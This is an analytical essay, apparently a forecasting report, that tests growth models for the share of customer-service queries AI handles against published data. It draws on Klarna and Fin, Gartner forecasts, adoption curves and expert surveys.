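Their theory also has trouble explaining why growth has sped up. They prove that if several technologies with equally steep S-curves arrive at regular intervals, the product of those curves looks roughly exponential, but its growth rate falls steadily until the last technology levels off. In METR's data, however, the doubling time has become shorter so far. The theory could allow for this acceleration if, for example, later technologies improve faster, but then it no longer predicts when the acceleration will end.

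Statistical fit can't show which growth pattern is right either. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from earlier in the year, fitted four growth patterns to METR's results and found that they described the past equally well. Their forecasts differed on when AI would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a month. Steady exponential growth gave September 2028, an accelerating curve gave November 2027, and a curve with a ceiling almost never reached that point. A commenter familiar with METR's method replied that the steady or slightly accelerating patterns would fit better if the data went back to 2019. The author added the older data, and the patterns still fitted almost equally well.

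Some critics think the question is badly posed. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat. Without such a scale, "exponential" describes the measure more than the ability. Nguyen and Fithian find that some tenfold increases in the time horizon are much easier than others, which supports part of Lewis's point, though they don't challenge METR's exponential trend.

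A forecast of query shares can partly avoid this problem, because a share has a natural scale and a known upper limit. The share can also rise along an S-curve while the time horizon grows exponentially, as in the earlier example of a lognormal stream of queries.

Even after a real plateau in ability, AI might still be able to handle a large share of queries. If time horizons had stopped at five hours, an AI with a sharp limit there could handle 92% of that stream, and one with METR's more gradual curve about 84%. In the department with the flawless AI, the AI can handle at most 76% until somebody changes the permissions, the connections or the rules.

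## The record of deployed services

Two companies have published figures for long enough to check the growth rules against data from real customers. Klarna runs its own AI assistant, and Fin, formerly Intercom, sells one to thousands of other businesses. Both have reasons to publish high numbers. Klarna was reportedly considering a stock market listing when it announced its assistant's results, and Fin advertises its resolution rate. Digital Applied (2026), an agency blog, warns that no independent party has audited Fin's rate.

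The bias is in one direction, which makes the published figures a little easier to interpret. A company that wants to impress investors or buyers has little reason to hide an increase in the share of queries its AI handles. If its published share stops rising, either the share has levelled off or the company has stopped updating the figure.

### Klarna's share since 2024

Klarna announced its assistant's first-month results in late February 2024, Fortune reported. According to OpenAI, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 a Klarna spokesperson told the trade publication CX Dive that it handled two-thirds of all customer inquiries. Since then Klarna's updates have described the amount of work the assistant does instead of its share of inquiries. CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off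 the Power of Intelligence* (2025) reports that it did the work of 853 agents in the third quarter of 2025. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave the latest figure, about 850, in a June interview with Semafor, *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026).

| Date | Share of queries | Equivalent in full-time agents |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two-thirds | 700 |
| May 2025 | Two-thirds | Not given |
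| Third quarter of 2025 | Not given | 853 |
| June 2026 | Not given | About 850 |

If the odds had grown by 10% a month from February 2024, the slowest of the four ways to apply 10%, the share would have reached 89% by May 2025. A tenth of that increase would be hard to see in a figure as round as "two-thirds", but most of the increase would be visible.

However, the May 2025 figure may come from Klarna's old announcement rather than a new measurement. The spokesperson also mentioned a 25% drop in repeat issues and resolution times of under two minutes, both of which appear in the first month's results.

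### How work can grow while the share stays level

From 700 agents to 853 is a rise of 22%. The AI's work, measured in agents, depends on three things besides the share:

agents replaced = total chats × AI's share × time a person would need per chat ÷ time an agent works

The simplest explanation for the rise is that Klarna had more chats. If the AI's 2.3 million chats in the first month were two-thirds of the total, Klarna had 3.45 million chats, and people handled the other 1.15 million without the AI. With 22% more chats and the same share, the AI would handle 2.8 million and people 1.4 million. Klarna's business was growing. The *KLAR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* gives 118 million active consumers, 28% more than a year earlier, and the *Annual Report 2025* gives a like-for-like rise of 20% in the value of purchases.

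The AI could also have moved on to longer chats. In the first month, it handled about 3,300 conversations for each agent it was said to replace. Someone working 160 hours a month would have to finish each one in about three minutes. That is much less than the 11 minutes customers used to need, though that figure may include waiting, and agents often handle several chats at once. If the AI's chats would now take a person three and a half minutes instead of about three, the AI is doing about a fifth more work with the same number of chats.

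There is weak evidence that this second explanation matters. *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, 2026) puts the assistant's volume at about 1.3 million inquiries a month, far below the original 2.3 million. But the article gives neither a date nor a source for the number, so it is only a reason not to assume that chat volume rose with the customer base.

The three-minute figure also suggests that the two-thirds of chats the assistant handled made up less than two-thirds of the work. Siemiatkowski told Semafor that the assistant took over the simplest errands. If the chats left to people took twice as long on average as the assistant's, the assistant was doing half of the work.

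### Klarna's costs before and after the assistant

A better source than a press release is the prospectus that Klarna filed with US regulators before selling shares, since a company can be sued for false statements in one. Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, took Klarna's annual spending on customer service and operations from it:

| Year | Customer service and operations | Change |
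|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | |
| 2023 | $240 million | −16% |
| 2024 | $203 million | −15% |

Klarna launched its assistant in February 2024 and estimated that it would add $40 million to that year's profit. Spending fell by $37 million in 2024, but it had already fallen by $47 million in 2023, before customers could use the assistant.

The assistant may still have saved money. The earlier savings may have come from measures that Klarna could take only once, in which case costs would have stopped falling in 2024 without the AI. CX Dive also reports that Klarna's customer service cost per transaction dropped from $0.32 to $0.19 between early 2023 and early 2025. Still, the total costs alone don't show when Klarna introduced the AI.

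### When companies go back to hiring people

In May 2025 Klarna said it was recruiting customer service staff again and wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* presents this as a retreat after service quality fell and customers grew dissatisfied.

Siemiatkowski rejects that account. In the Semafor interview, he said that the AI had taken on more work since 2024 and that the new recruits were meant to provide better service, which customers would come to see as VIP treatment. He conceded that the AI fails when Klarna's systems don't give it the right context. He also thinks it's natural for customers to demand a human when they get a "no" from a robot.

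Siemiatkowski has an obvious interest in this version, but the published figures are consistent with it. Klarna changed its hiring policy, and no source reports a fall in the AI's share. Rising demand alone could have required new staff. If the number of chats grew by 22% and the AI's share stayed at two-thirds, human agents had about 250,000 more chats to handle each month, enough work for 76 agents at the pace implied by Klarna's comparison. Klarna would need more agents than that if chats handled by people take longer.

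The Commonwealth Bank case is a clearer reversal, because the bank admitted that the 45 roles it had cut weren't redundant. But it too concerned jobs, and there is no before-and-after figure for the share of queries AI handled. Reversals like these are good evidence that managers overestimated how much work AI would remove, but weak evidence about how many queries it resolves.

### Fin's average resolution rate

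Fin has more published figures than Klarna, and they have risen much more. They measure the share of conversations Fin resolves among those it takes part in, and also count a conversation as resolved when the customer leaves without complaint.

| Date | Average resolution rate | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 23% | First version |
| Autumn 2024 | 51% | Not given |
| Early 2025 | 54% | Not given |
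| Autumn 2025 | 66% | More than 6,000 |
| March 2026 | 67% | More than 7,000 |
| June 2026 | 76% | About 12,000 |
| November 2026 | 76% | More than 12,000 |

The first two figures come from Intercom's *Meet Fin 2*, the keynote that launched Fin's second version, and the third comes from Intercom's product page. Fin announced the 66% when it launched its third version, and Intercom gave the 67% when it changed its pricing on 12 March 2026. The 76% was being quoted by 15 June, when Salesforce, a business software company, agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B* (2026) gives the number of customers on that day. Salesforce (2026) repeated the 76% when it completed the purchase in September, and the figure was still on Fin's website in mid-November.

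Fin describes this record as a gain of 1% every month, meaning one percentage point. That is the correct average for the 25 months from October 2024 to November 2026, when the rate rose by 25 points. But the published figures rose unevenly, gaining one point in the five months to March 2026, nine in the next three months and none in the five after that.

Some of the unevenness may come from outdated figures. The count of Fin's product updates on the November website stops at June, so the resolution rate given there may also date from June. If so, the page's claim of monthly growth appears beside a rate that hasn't been updated in five months.

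### Four extrapolations and a test

In March 2026, a forecaster could have fitted each of the four growth rules to the 17 months since Fin 2, during which the rate rose from 51% to 67%. The next table shows the resulting forecasts. The straight line uses Fin's own figure of one percentage point a month.

| Growth rule | June 2026 | November 2026 | Date of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate grows 1.6% a month | 70.3% | 76.2% | Early 2028 |
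| Rate gains 1 point a month | 70% | 75% | October 2028 |
| Odds grow 4.0% a month | 69.6% | 73.5% | December 2032 |
| Unresolved share shrinks 2.3% a month | 69.2% | 72.6% | Spring 2036 |
| Published figure | 76% | 76% | |

The straight-line projection reaches 98% in about two and a half years, while the projection based on a shrinking unresolved share takes ten years. Yet their forecasts differ by less than one point for June and by 2.4 points for November. All four June forecasts were at least five points too low, so their shared error is several times larger than the differences between them.

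Compounding came closest in November, but it would put Fin's rate above 100% from the spring of 2028.

One new figure also moves the slowest forecast for resolving 98% of queries from 2036 to early 2034. This forecast is fitted to the whole period from October 2024 to November 2026, and the fit now has the unresolved share shrinking by 2.8% a month. If the 76% figure is really from June, the share shrinks by 3.5% a month and the forecast date is 2032.

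A longer history is more informative, because a correct rule should give the same rate in every period.

| Period | Resolution rate | Points a month | Growth of the rate | Growth of the odds | Shrinkage of the unresolved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to October 2024 | 23% to 51% | 1.5 | 4.3% | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| October 2024 to March 2026 | 51% to 67% | 0.9 | 1.6% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| March to November 2026 | 67% to 76% | 1.1 | 1.6% | 5.7% | 3.9% |

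Only the last column stays nearly constant over the first three years. The share of conversations Fin failed to resolve fell each month by a little over 2% of its previous level, whether that share was three-quarters or a third. Forecasts made in 2024 using the odds or the straight line would have overestimated Fin's progress by March 2026.

The pattern broke after March 2026, when the unresolved share began to shrink almost twice as fast, so the rule that had worked best now gave the lowest forecast. The early part of the pattern is also a little doubtful. In the autumn 2025 keynote, Fin said the resolution rate had reached 52% within a year of the launch, which would mean it rose much faster at first and then stayed flat for half a year.

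I would prefer to read such a record as a shrinking share of unresolved queries, with wide error bars, but the reasons for the break matter more than the choice of curve.

### What the average hides

Fin's average covers a different set of companies each time it is calculated. New customers can lower it even if every existing customer improves. Suppose 1,000 companies raise their rate from 70% to 76%, and another 1,000 join at 50%. The average falls to 63%. Departures can raise the average even if no company improves. Suppose 1,000 companies average 60%, and the worst 200, which average 30%, leave. The average rises to 67.5%.

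The number of customers reportedly grew from more than 7,000 in March 2026 to about 12,000 in June. According to Fin's marketing guide, initial deployments across the industry typically resolve 40% to 60% of queries. If the 5,000 new customers had started at 50% and every company counted equally, the original 7,000 would have needed to average about 95% to bring the overall rate to 76%. That average isn't possible, because Fin reports a rate of 84% for customers at the 90th percentile.

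So either the newcomers started much higher, or the average gives more weight to companies with more conversations, or the two customer counts aren't comparable. Weighting is plausible, because Fin was resolving almost 2 million conversations a week in March and a little over 2 million in June, so the newcomers can't have brought many. When Fin had just over 4,000 customers, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, published an average of 56% for those in their first 30 days, so new companies also seem to start well above the bottom of the guide's range.

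The highest rates among customers have risen much less than the average. At the Fin 2 launch in 2024, the highest rates were already around 86%. A year later a fifth of customers were above 80%, and in 2026 nine out of ten were still at or below 84%. Most of the rise in the average therefore seems to come from other companies catching up with the leaders, which can't continue once they have caught up. For the average to reach 98%, almost every customer would have to do far better than the top tenth does now.

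Even then, the 98% would apply only to conversations Fin takes part in. If a company involves Fin in 70% of its conversations and gets the average resolution rate, AI resolves 53% of the total.

### Single companies

A single company's record is not affected by changes in which companies are counted. Intercom has used Fin for its own customer support since the beginning. Intercom's *Transformation in action* reports that the resolution rate was initially just over 25% and that Fin now resolves over 81% of all support volume.

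Over those three years, Intercom also turned its help centre manager into a "knowledge manager" who writes for Fin, and set a target for Fin to resolve at least half of the questions about every new product from launch day. It created a job for designing conversations, gave Fin procedures for troubleshooting, and set aside staff time for improving Fin. It also planned to offer support to website visitors and people on free trials, who may ask different questions from paying customers. The initial 25% came from a trial with a subset of customers, so the two figures describe different sets of queries.

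Demand more than quadrupled over the period. If staff handled every query in 2022, then for every 100 they handled that year there would now be 400, of which Fin would resolve 324 and staff 76. Fin's 81% share would therefore have reduced the number of queries staff handle by only about a quarter. Intercom's estimate that it would have needed at least 100 more support employees without Fin refers to avoided hiring, not job cuts.

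Improvement at a single company can be very fast. *How Pupil Progress went from 55% to 75% Fin Resolution Rate* (Conor, 2025) introduces an interview with Tobi Davis, head of customer experience at Pupil Progress. Davis's team rewrote the help pages and put Fin at the front of the support process, and the resolution rate rose from about 55% to about 75% in two months. The share of queries left unresolved shrank by about 25% a month, the pace that Calacanis's forecast for 2024 required. The resolution rate then held steady at 75% to 80%.

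*Past the 50% plateau* (Conor, 2026) describes a similar halt at a lower level. Once teams get Fin to about 50%, adding more help articles makes no difference, because no article can answer the remaining questions. To get further, Fin needs access to the customer's own data and permission to act on it. This is one practitioner's account, but it fits the idea of a ceiling that rises in steps.

### Which rule fits which record

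The four growth rules fit Klarna's share only if the growth rate is zero. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling near two-thirds would fit, but so would almost any curve that flattens, because there are only two measurements and the second may just repeat the first. The share of chats that bots close at Comm100's customers has also levelled off, at about half of Klarna's figure.

Fin's average is consistent with an unresolved share that shrank steadily until March 2026 and then changed in a sudden step. Pupil Progress's record looks like a single step. A smooth average could easily consist of thousands of such steps, taken by different companies at different times. If so, its slope depends on how soon companies do the work as well as on how quickly models improve.

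No deployed service's record supports the claim that AI's share of queries compounds at close to 10% a month. Fin's rate grew by 4.3% a month when it was low and by 1.6% a month later.

### Explaining the jump of spring 2026

Fin's rise from 67% to 76% is the largest recent change in these records. It has at least four possible causes: a better model, better company documents, easier queries and looser counting.

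The model is the obvious candidate. Fin switched to its own model, Apex, about a week after publishing the 67%, going by the date of Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026). The gaming company's rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight, which left little time for its documents or its customers' questions to change. If the odds of resolution had risen as much for everyone, the average would have gone from 67% to about 74%. But Fin chose that customer as its example and called the jump the largest it had seen from a single improvement, so the typical gain was probably smaller. A second version, Apex 2.0, may have raised the average further. Fin reports that it produced 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the first, a count that excludes customers who leave without confirming.

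A change in counting alone could produce the whole rise. Intercom changed what counts as involvement in mid-2026. If that removed 12 of every 100 conversations from the total, the same 67 resolutions would be 76% of the remaining 88. The change may have come too late to affect the June figure, but it could affect any comparison between March and November.

Easier queries are a less likely explanation. For them alone to raise the rate from 67% to 76%, Fin's customers would have had to receive about 38 extra queries for every 100, all of which Fin resolved. Resolutions would then have risen by more than half, but the published weekly totals hardly changed. Better documents raised the rate at Pupil Progress, but thousands of companies are unlikely to have rewritten their help pages in the same three months.

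The new model is therefore the most probable main cause, though it is unknown how much the change in counting contributed. Over longer periods, such as the three years at Intercom's own support desk, changes to documents and routing had time to matter just as much.

Intercom has the data to separate improvements in Fin from changes in documents, customers and counting rules. While developing Fin's second version, it ran more than 120 experiments that split conversations between two versions of the system at the same time, so those other factors were the same for both. Even if these experiments accounted for the entire rise in the resolution rate from 23% to 51%, the average gain was only about a quarter of a percentage point. Intercom also found that changes that raised the resolution rate often made Fin give more wrong answers, and that the questions got harder as the rate went up.

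## Adoption and the forecasts that include it

An AI system can only handle the queries that somebody sends it. That choice depends on price, effort, responsibility and habit as well as on the quality of the answers, so a forecast needs a figure for adoption as well as one for coverage. The simplest way to combine them is

share handled = coverage × fraction of answerable queries sent to the AI

Suppose an AI can answer 80% of the queries in a stream and receives a fifth of those, so it handles 16% of the stream. If three years later it can answer 95% and receives three-fifths of those, it handles 57%.

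| | Coverage | Fraction sent | Share handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| If only the AI had improved | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| If only adoption had grown | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Three years later | 95% | 60% | 57% |

The AI improved a lot, with its odds of being able to answer a query rising from 4 to 1 (80%) to 19 to 1 (95%). But that improvement alone would have added 3 percentage points to the share of queries it handled, compared with 32 from the growth in adoption alone. Even a perfect AI would have handled only 20% of all queries if people had kept sending it a fifth of them.

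When adoption is already high, coverage matters more. Fin resolves 81% of all queries at Intercom's own support desk, so at least 81% must already reach it, and routing more queries to it can't raise the resolved share much.

A weak system can also handle more queries than a strong one if it receives more of them. An AI that can answer 30% of queries and receives all of them handles 30%, compared with 19% for the strong but little-used system in the second row. Social Security's phone automation handles so many calls largely because the agency routes callers to it.

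For small changes, the growth rate of the share is roughly the sum of the growth rates of coverage and adoption. The share can therefore compound at 10% a month for a while even if the AI barely improves. A company that starts by sending its AI a fifth of the answerable queries could sustain that rate through adoption alone for about 17 months, when the AI would be receiving all of them.

The formula has two practical weaknesses. It assumes that the AI resolves every answerable query it receives, but in the stream of 1,000 it resolved 600 out of 630. Also, companies usually know what fraction of all queries goes to the AI, not what fraction of the answerable ones does. If 40% of all queries go to an AI with 80% coverage, the share handled could be as high as 40% if users send only queries it can answer, or as low as 20% if they send it all the queries it can't answer. If users chose which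 queries to send at random, the share would be 32%.

### Why a capable system goes unused

A company has little reason to automate a query if a person can answer it more cheaply. Fin charges $0.99 per resolution, but Gartner (2026) predicts that resolving a query with generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore employees cost per query. Gartner expects the cost to rise as data centres become more expensive, AI vendors stop subsidising their prices, and companies give AI harder cases that use more tokens.

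The prediction is more convincing for hard cases than for easy ones. Fin's switch to its own, much cheaper model suggests that the price of a simple answer could fall instead. If the price reached $3 for every query, companies with cheap offshore staff might keep using them for the short, easy queries that AI answers best.

Setting up the system also costs money. Gartner (2022) estimated that integration cost $1,000 to $1,500 per AI agent and that large deployments could take years, so it expected organisations with at least 2,500 contact-centre staff to adopt first. Connecting an AI to payment systems still takes engineers, but language models have since made simple deployments much easier. Pupil Progress, for example, raised its resolution rate by 20 points in only two months.

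Some organisations may also want an employee to be responsible for the outcome. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) sorted 13,275 AI applications by main work activity. They found that 92% of the applications fell under 6.8% of activities, and none fell under authorising or assigning. They suggest accountability, people's preferences and workplace norms as possible reasons. Their data show which products exist, not how much people use them, so the gaps could also mean that AI does these activities badly or that nobody has found a way to sell AI products for them.

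Regulation could move queries back to people. Gartner expects that by 2028, rules guaranteeing access to a human will increase the number of queries staff handle by 30%, because customers would ask for a person from the start. In the stream of 1,000, staff would handle 520 queries instead of 400, and the AI's share would drop from 60% to 48% without any change in the AI. This depends on governments passing such rules and on customers using them as much as Gartner expects.

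Habit delays adoption even when the AI is free. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes research by Padilla, Lam, Lambrecht and Hollenbeck, who followed 2,041 Americans as they began using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. They defined adopters as people who visited a chatbot at least once a week for three weeks in a row, and compared them with people who hadn't started yet.

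For about 20 weeks, the adopters used search engines as much as before. Then their searches fell, eventually to 21.7% below the earlier average. Searches containing words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady. The researchers think people spent the first months learning which questions a chatbot answered well. A survey taken after three weeks would have counted these people as AI users about four months before their searches changed.

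### Who decides where a query goes

AI's share of queries can grow at different speeds depending on whether users, employers or providers decide where queries go. When users decide, the share tends to rise gradually because millions of people change their habits at different times. An employer can redirect all of a company's support chats in a day, and a provider such as Google can redirect a whole country's queries just as quickly.

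Google's AI products show how much adoption depends on whether users have to choose the AI. Users have to choose AI Mode, which writes an answer instead of listing links. PPC Land reports that it made up only 0.16% of US desktop visits in March 2026, up from 0.06% three months earlier, in a panel run by the data company Datos. Traditional search made up about 10% of US desktop use in late 2025, according to Tubefilter (2026), which also cites Datos. Google's AI summaries appear without users choosing them, and UCLA Anderson Review puts them on about a fifth of results pages, though some trackers' estimates are higher.

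Before choosing a curve, a forecaster should find out who decides whether a stream of queries goes to AI. A smooth curve suits a stream where individuals decide. For a single company's support desk, the date of the next contract or product launch may be more useful than a curve.

### Penn Wharton's adoption curve

A diffusion curve shows what fraction of people or organisations use a technology at each point after its launch. It is usually S-shaped, for the reasons given earlier for logistic growth. But the curve measures only how many users there are, and a user may send the AI only a few queries.

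The share of workers who use AI can be much larger than the share of work it assists. About 26.4% of US workers used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024, but it assisted only about 4.1% of work hours that November. If both estimates are right, AI assisted the average user for about a sixth of their working time. The hours estimate is rough, ranging from 1.6% to 6.6%.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used a diffusion curve in a projection published in September 2025. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, multiplies three quantities:

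affected share of the economy = exposed share × fraction worth automating × adoption rate

The exposed share is 40% of labour income, and Arnon assumes the same share applies to GDP. Arnon calculated the 40% from ratings of how much of each work task AI could do. Tasks where AI could do less than half the work counted as zero, and the rest counted for 70% to 100%, depending on how much AI could do.

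Arnon then assumes that automating 23% of the exposed work will eventually be worthwhile. That work would account for 9.2% of GDP, a share that rises to about 15% over two decades as exposed industries grow and more tasks become profitable to automate.

The timeline comes from four earlier technologies, each dated from its first mass-market product:

| Technology | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 |
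| Internet | Netscape, 1995 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon S3, 2006 |
| Smartphone | iPhone, 2007 |

For each of the four technologies, 40% to 50% of workers were using it within about ten years, and adoption then slowed sharply. Arnon combined the four adoption curves and applied the result to generative AI, counting from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Arnon projected that businesses would adopt AI for nearly all the worthwhile tasks within about 15 years. Workers appeared to take up generative AI somewhat faster than this pattern at first.

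The result depends less on the timeline than on the share of exposed work assumed to be worth automating, which is 23%. If every business had adopted AI the day the projection came out, AI would still have affected less than 10% of GDP. If 60% of exposed work proved worth automating, it would affect 24%. The MIT projection of 88% to 97% success on text-based job tasks by 2030 is a reason to expect the share worth automating to rise, although a task AI can do isn't always worth automating.

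An average for the whole economy is also a poor guide to customer queries. Arnon rates 75.5% of office and administrative work as exposed, and 23% of that is about 17%, but bots at Comm100's customers were already closing about 34% of chats in 2024. Chats aren't the same as working time, but applying the general 23% to support would probably have produced a forecast that was too low from the start. However, Arnon's "automation" includes tools that help an employee work faster, so even the 15% includes work that AI doesn't handle alone.

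### Chatbots spread faster than earlier technologies

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares ChatGPT with technologies such as electricity, telephones and microwave ovens. Newer technologies have generally reached most US households sooner than older ones. Epoch extended that trend to estimate how long a typical technology launched in 2022 would take to spread.

| Share of the US population | Expected from the trend | ChatGPT, weekly use |
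|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 8 years | Just under 2 years |
| 30% | About 10.5 years | About 2.5 years |

The share of Americans using ChatGPT rose from 10% to 30% in about six months, which means the odds that an American used it grew by about 25% a month. The trend for earlier technologies implies growth of less than 5% a month over the same range.

This comparison favours ChatGPT, because it has a free version and runs on devices people already owned, whereas a household had to buy a microwave oven. Epoch also estimated US users from website traffic and compared individuals with households, but errors from these methods are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in speed.

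Weekly use is also a low bar, since Epoch estimates that only 7.4% of Americans used ChatGPT daily in March 2025. Using data from the payment card company Ramp, Epoch found that nearly 40% of businesses were paying for AI, and a simple S-curve put the figure at about 80% by 2028. Ramp's customers may be unusually early adopters, and a business counts as paying even if only one team uses the product.

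Epoch's evidence therefore weakens Arnon's timeline more than it weakens the estimate of how much work AI will eventually affect. People clearly try AI sooner than they tried computers, but it is less clear that they hand over their work to it sooner.

### Scoring Gartner's forecasts

Few organisations publish a share together with a date, which makes Gartner's forecasts useful even when they are vague.

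| Made | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | AI automates one in ten contact-centre interactions, up from 1.6% | 2026 | Can't be scored |
| February 2024 | Traditional search volume falls by 25% | 2026 | Wrong, if volume means the number of searches |
| March 2025 | AI resolves 80% of common customer service issues | 2029 | Not due, and "common" has no definition |

The 2022 forecast implies that the share grows by 58% a year. Compounding was reasonable at such a low share, but at the same rate the share would rise from 10% to 62.5% in four more years and to almost 99% in five. If the odds instead grew at the constant rate implied by the forecast, the share would be about 43% after four years and 55% after five.

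Gartner didn't make clear whether a partly automated interaction counted towards the one in ten. It said that AI could automate "all or part" of an interaction, for example by collecting the customer's name and policy number before a person took over. The size of the predicted savings suggests that some would come from partial automation. Gartner expected AI to cut labour costs by $80 billion in 2026 across a workforce of about 17 million. If the savings came only from replacing a tenth of the work, each employee would have to cost about $47,000 a year, which seems high for a worldwide average.

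There is also no count of the world's contact-centre interactions to compare with the forecast. If bots everywhere performed as they do at Comm100's customers, companies with about 29% of all interactions would need to use them for bots to handle one in ten worldwide. That is plausible, but the published figures come from companies that already use AI. Fin's 2 million resolutions a week are a small part of the total. If 17 million people each handled 20 contacts a day, a tenth of their weekly contacts would be about 170 million.

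The search forecast is easier to judge. Gartner (2024) predicted that chatbots would replace many searches, but gave no starting year and didn't define search volume. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google's search queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years. Pichai has an interest in saying so, but Google had 94% of the US desktop search-engine market in March, so a 25% fall in all searches would have been easy to notice. Gartner (2026) itself concluded in January that AI tools were "far from replacing traditional channels".

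Other measures fit the forecast better. Tubefilter reports that the number of searches per US Google user was 20% lower in late 2025 than a year earlier, though it was roughly flat in Europe. The US number then recovered from 95.3 in December to 102.5 in March, according to PPC Land. These figures exclude phones, where about two-thirds of searches take place. If "traditional" excludes any search with an AI summary, traditional search may have fallen by far more than 25%.

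The behaviour of early chatbot users helps explain why the forecast was too high. Their searches fell by 21.7%, so even if everyone had adopted chatbots and reacted the same way, total searches would have fallen by less than the forecast 25%. If 30% of searchers had done so, total searches would have fallen by 6.5%, a drop that ordinary growth could easily offset.

The third forecast has a similar problem because Gartner (2025) didn't say which customer service issues count as common. In the earlier example of a company with 200 topics, the 28 most common topics cover two-thirds of queries, so resolving 80% of those queries would resolve 53% of the total. If the common topics covered only half of all queries, the share resolved would be 40%.

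Along with this forecast, Gartner predicted a 30% cut in operating costs. Ten months later, it predicted that most organisations would give up trying to cut costs through automation. Both predictions could come true only if the savings came mostly from a minority of companies, or if most companies gave up after making them.

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations planning large cuts to their customer service staff would abandon those plans. This is consistent with AI resolving most common issues, because the remaining queries take longer and the total number of queries can grow.

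Forecasters can also underestimate adoption. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

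An outdated starting figure explains part of that miss. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion when it was already about $6.4 billion. If forecasters had applied the same growth to the correct figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion, still well below the actual figure. Revenue depends on prices and on how heavily each customer uses the product, so it measures adoption only indirectly. But growth this fast is hard to explain without much more use.

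### What experts expect by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from a panel of 339 experts.

One question asked what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist on several dates. According to the wording reproduced in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the answer will come from a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study or a similar study chosen by a panel. The median expert predicted 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10% for 2030. Experts weren't very sure of their 2030 forecasts, and the median expert saw a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 9%.

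These forecasts also had an unreliable starting point. The survey gave participants a baseline of about 2% of work hours assisted by AI, but a later version of the underlying study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1% for November 2024. By the time the experts answered, AI use may therefore already have reached the level they predicted for 2025. An expert who assumed ninefold growth would have to raise the 2030 forecast from 18% to 37%, while one who simply thought 18% was plausible would have no reason to change it.

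These forecasts include hours that people work with AI's help, so they don't predict the share AI will handle by itself. They are also hard to check against current figures, which use different units. Epoch AI cites a Gallup poll from June 2025 in which 19% of workers used AI at least a few times a week, up from 11% in 2023. Iscenko and colleagues found that AI was used in 21% of tasks in the median occupation with any AI use, including tasks that AI helps with only occasionally.

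The panel may have been too cautious about AI's ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. GPT-6 Astra reportedly succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 40 hours. Earlier models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter to a tenth as long as those they completed half the time. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of somewhere between four and ten hours, so AI may already have reached the experts' 2030 milestone. The panel's forecast for work hours could still be right, because it also depends on how much of the working day people choose to spend with AI.
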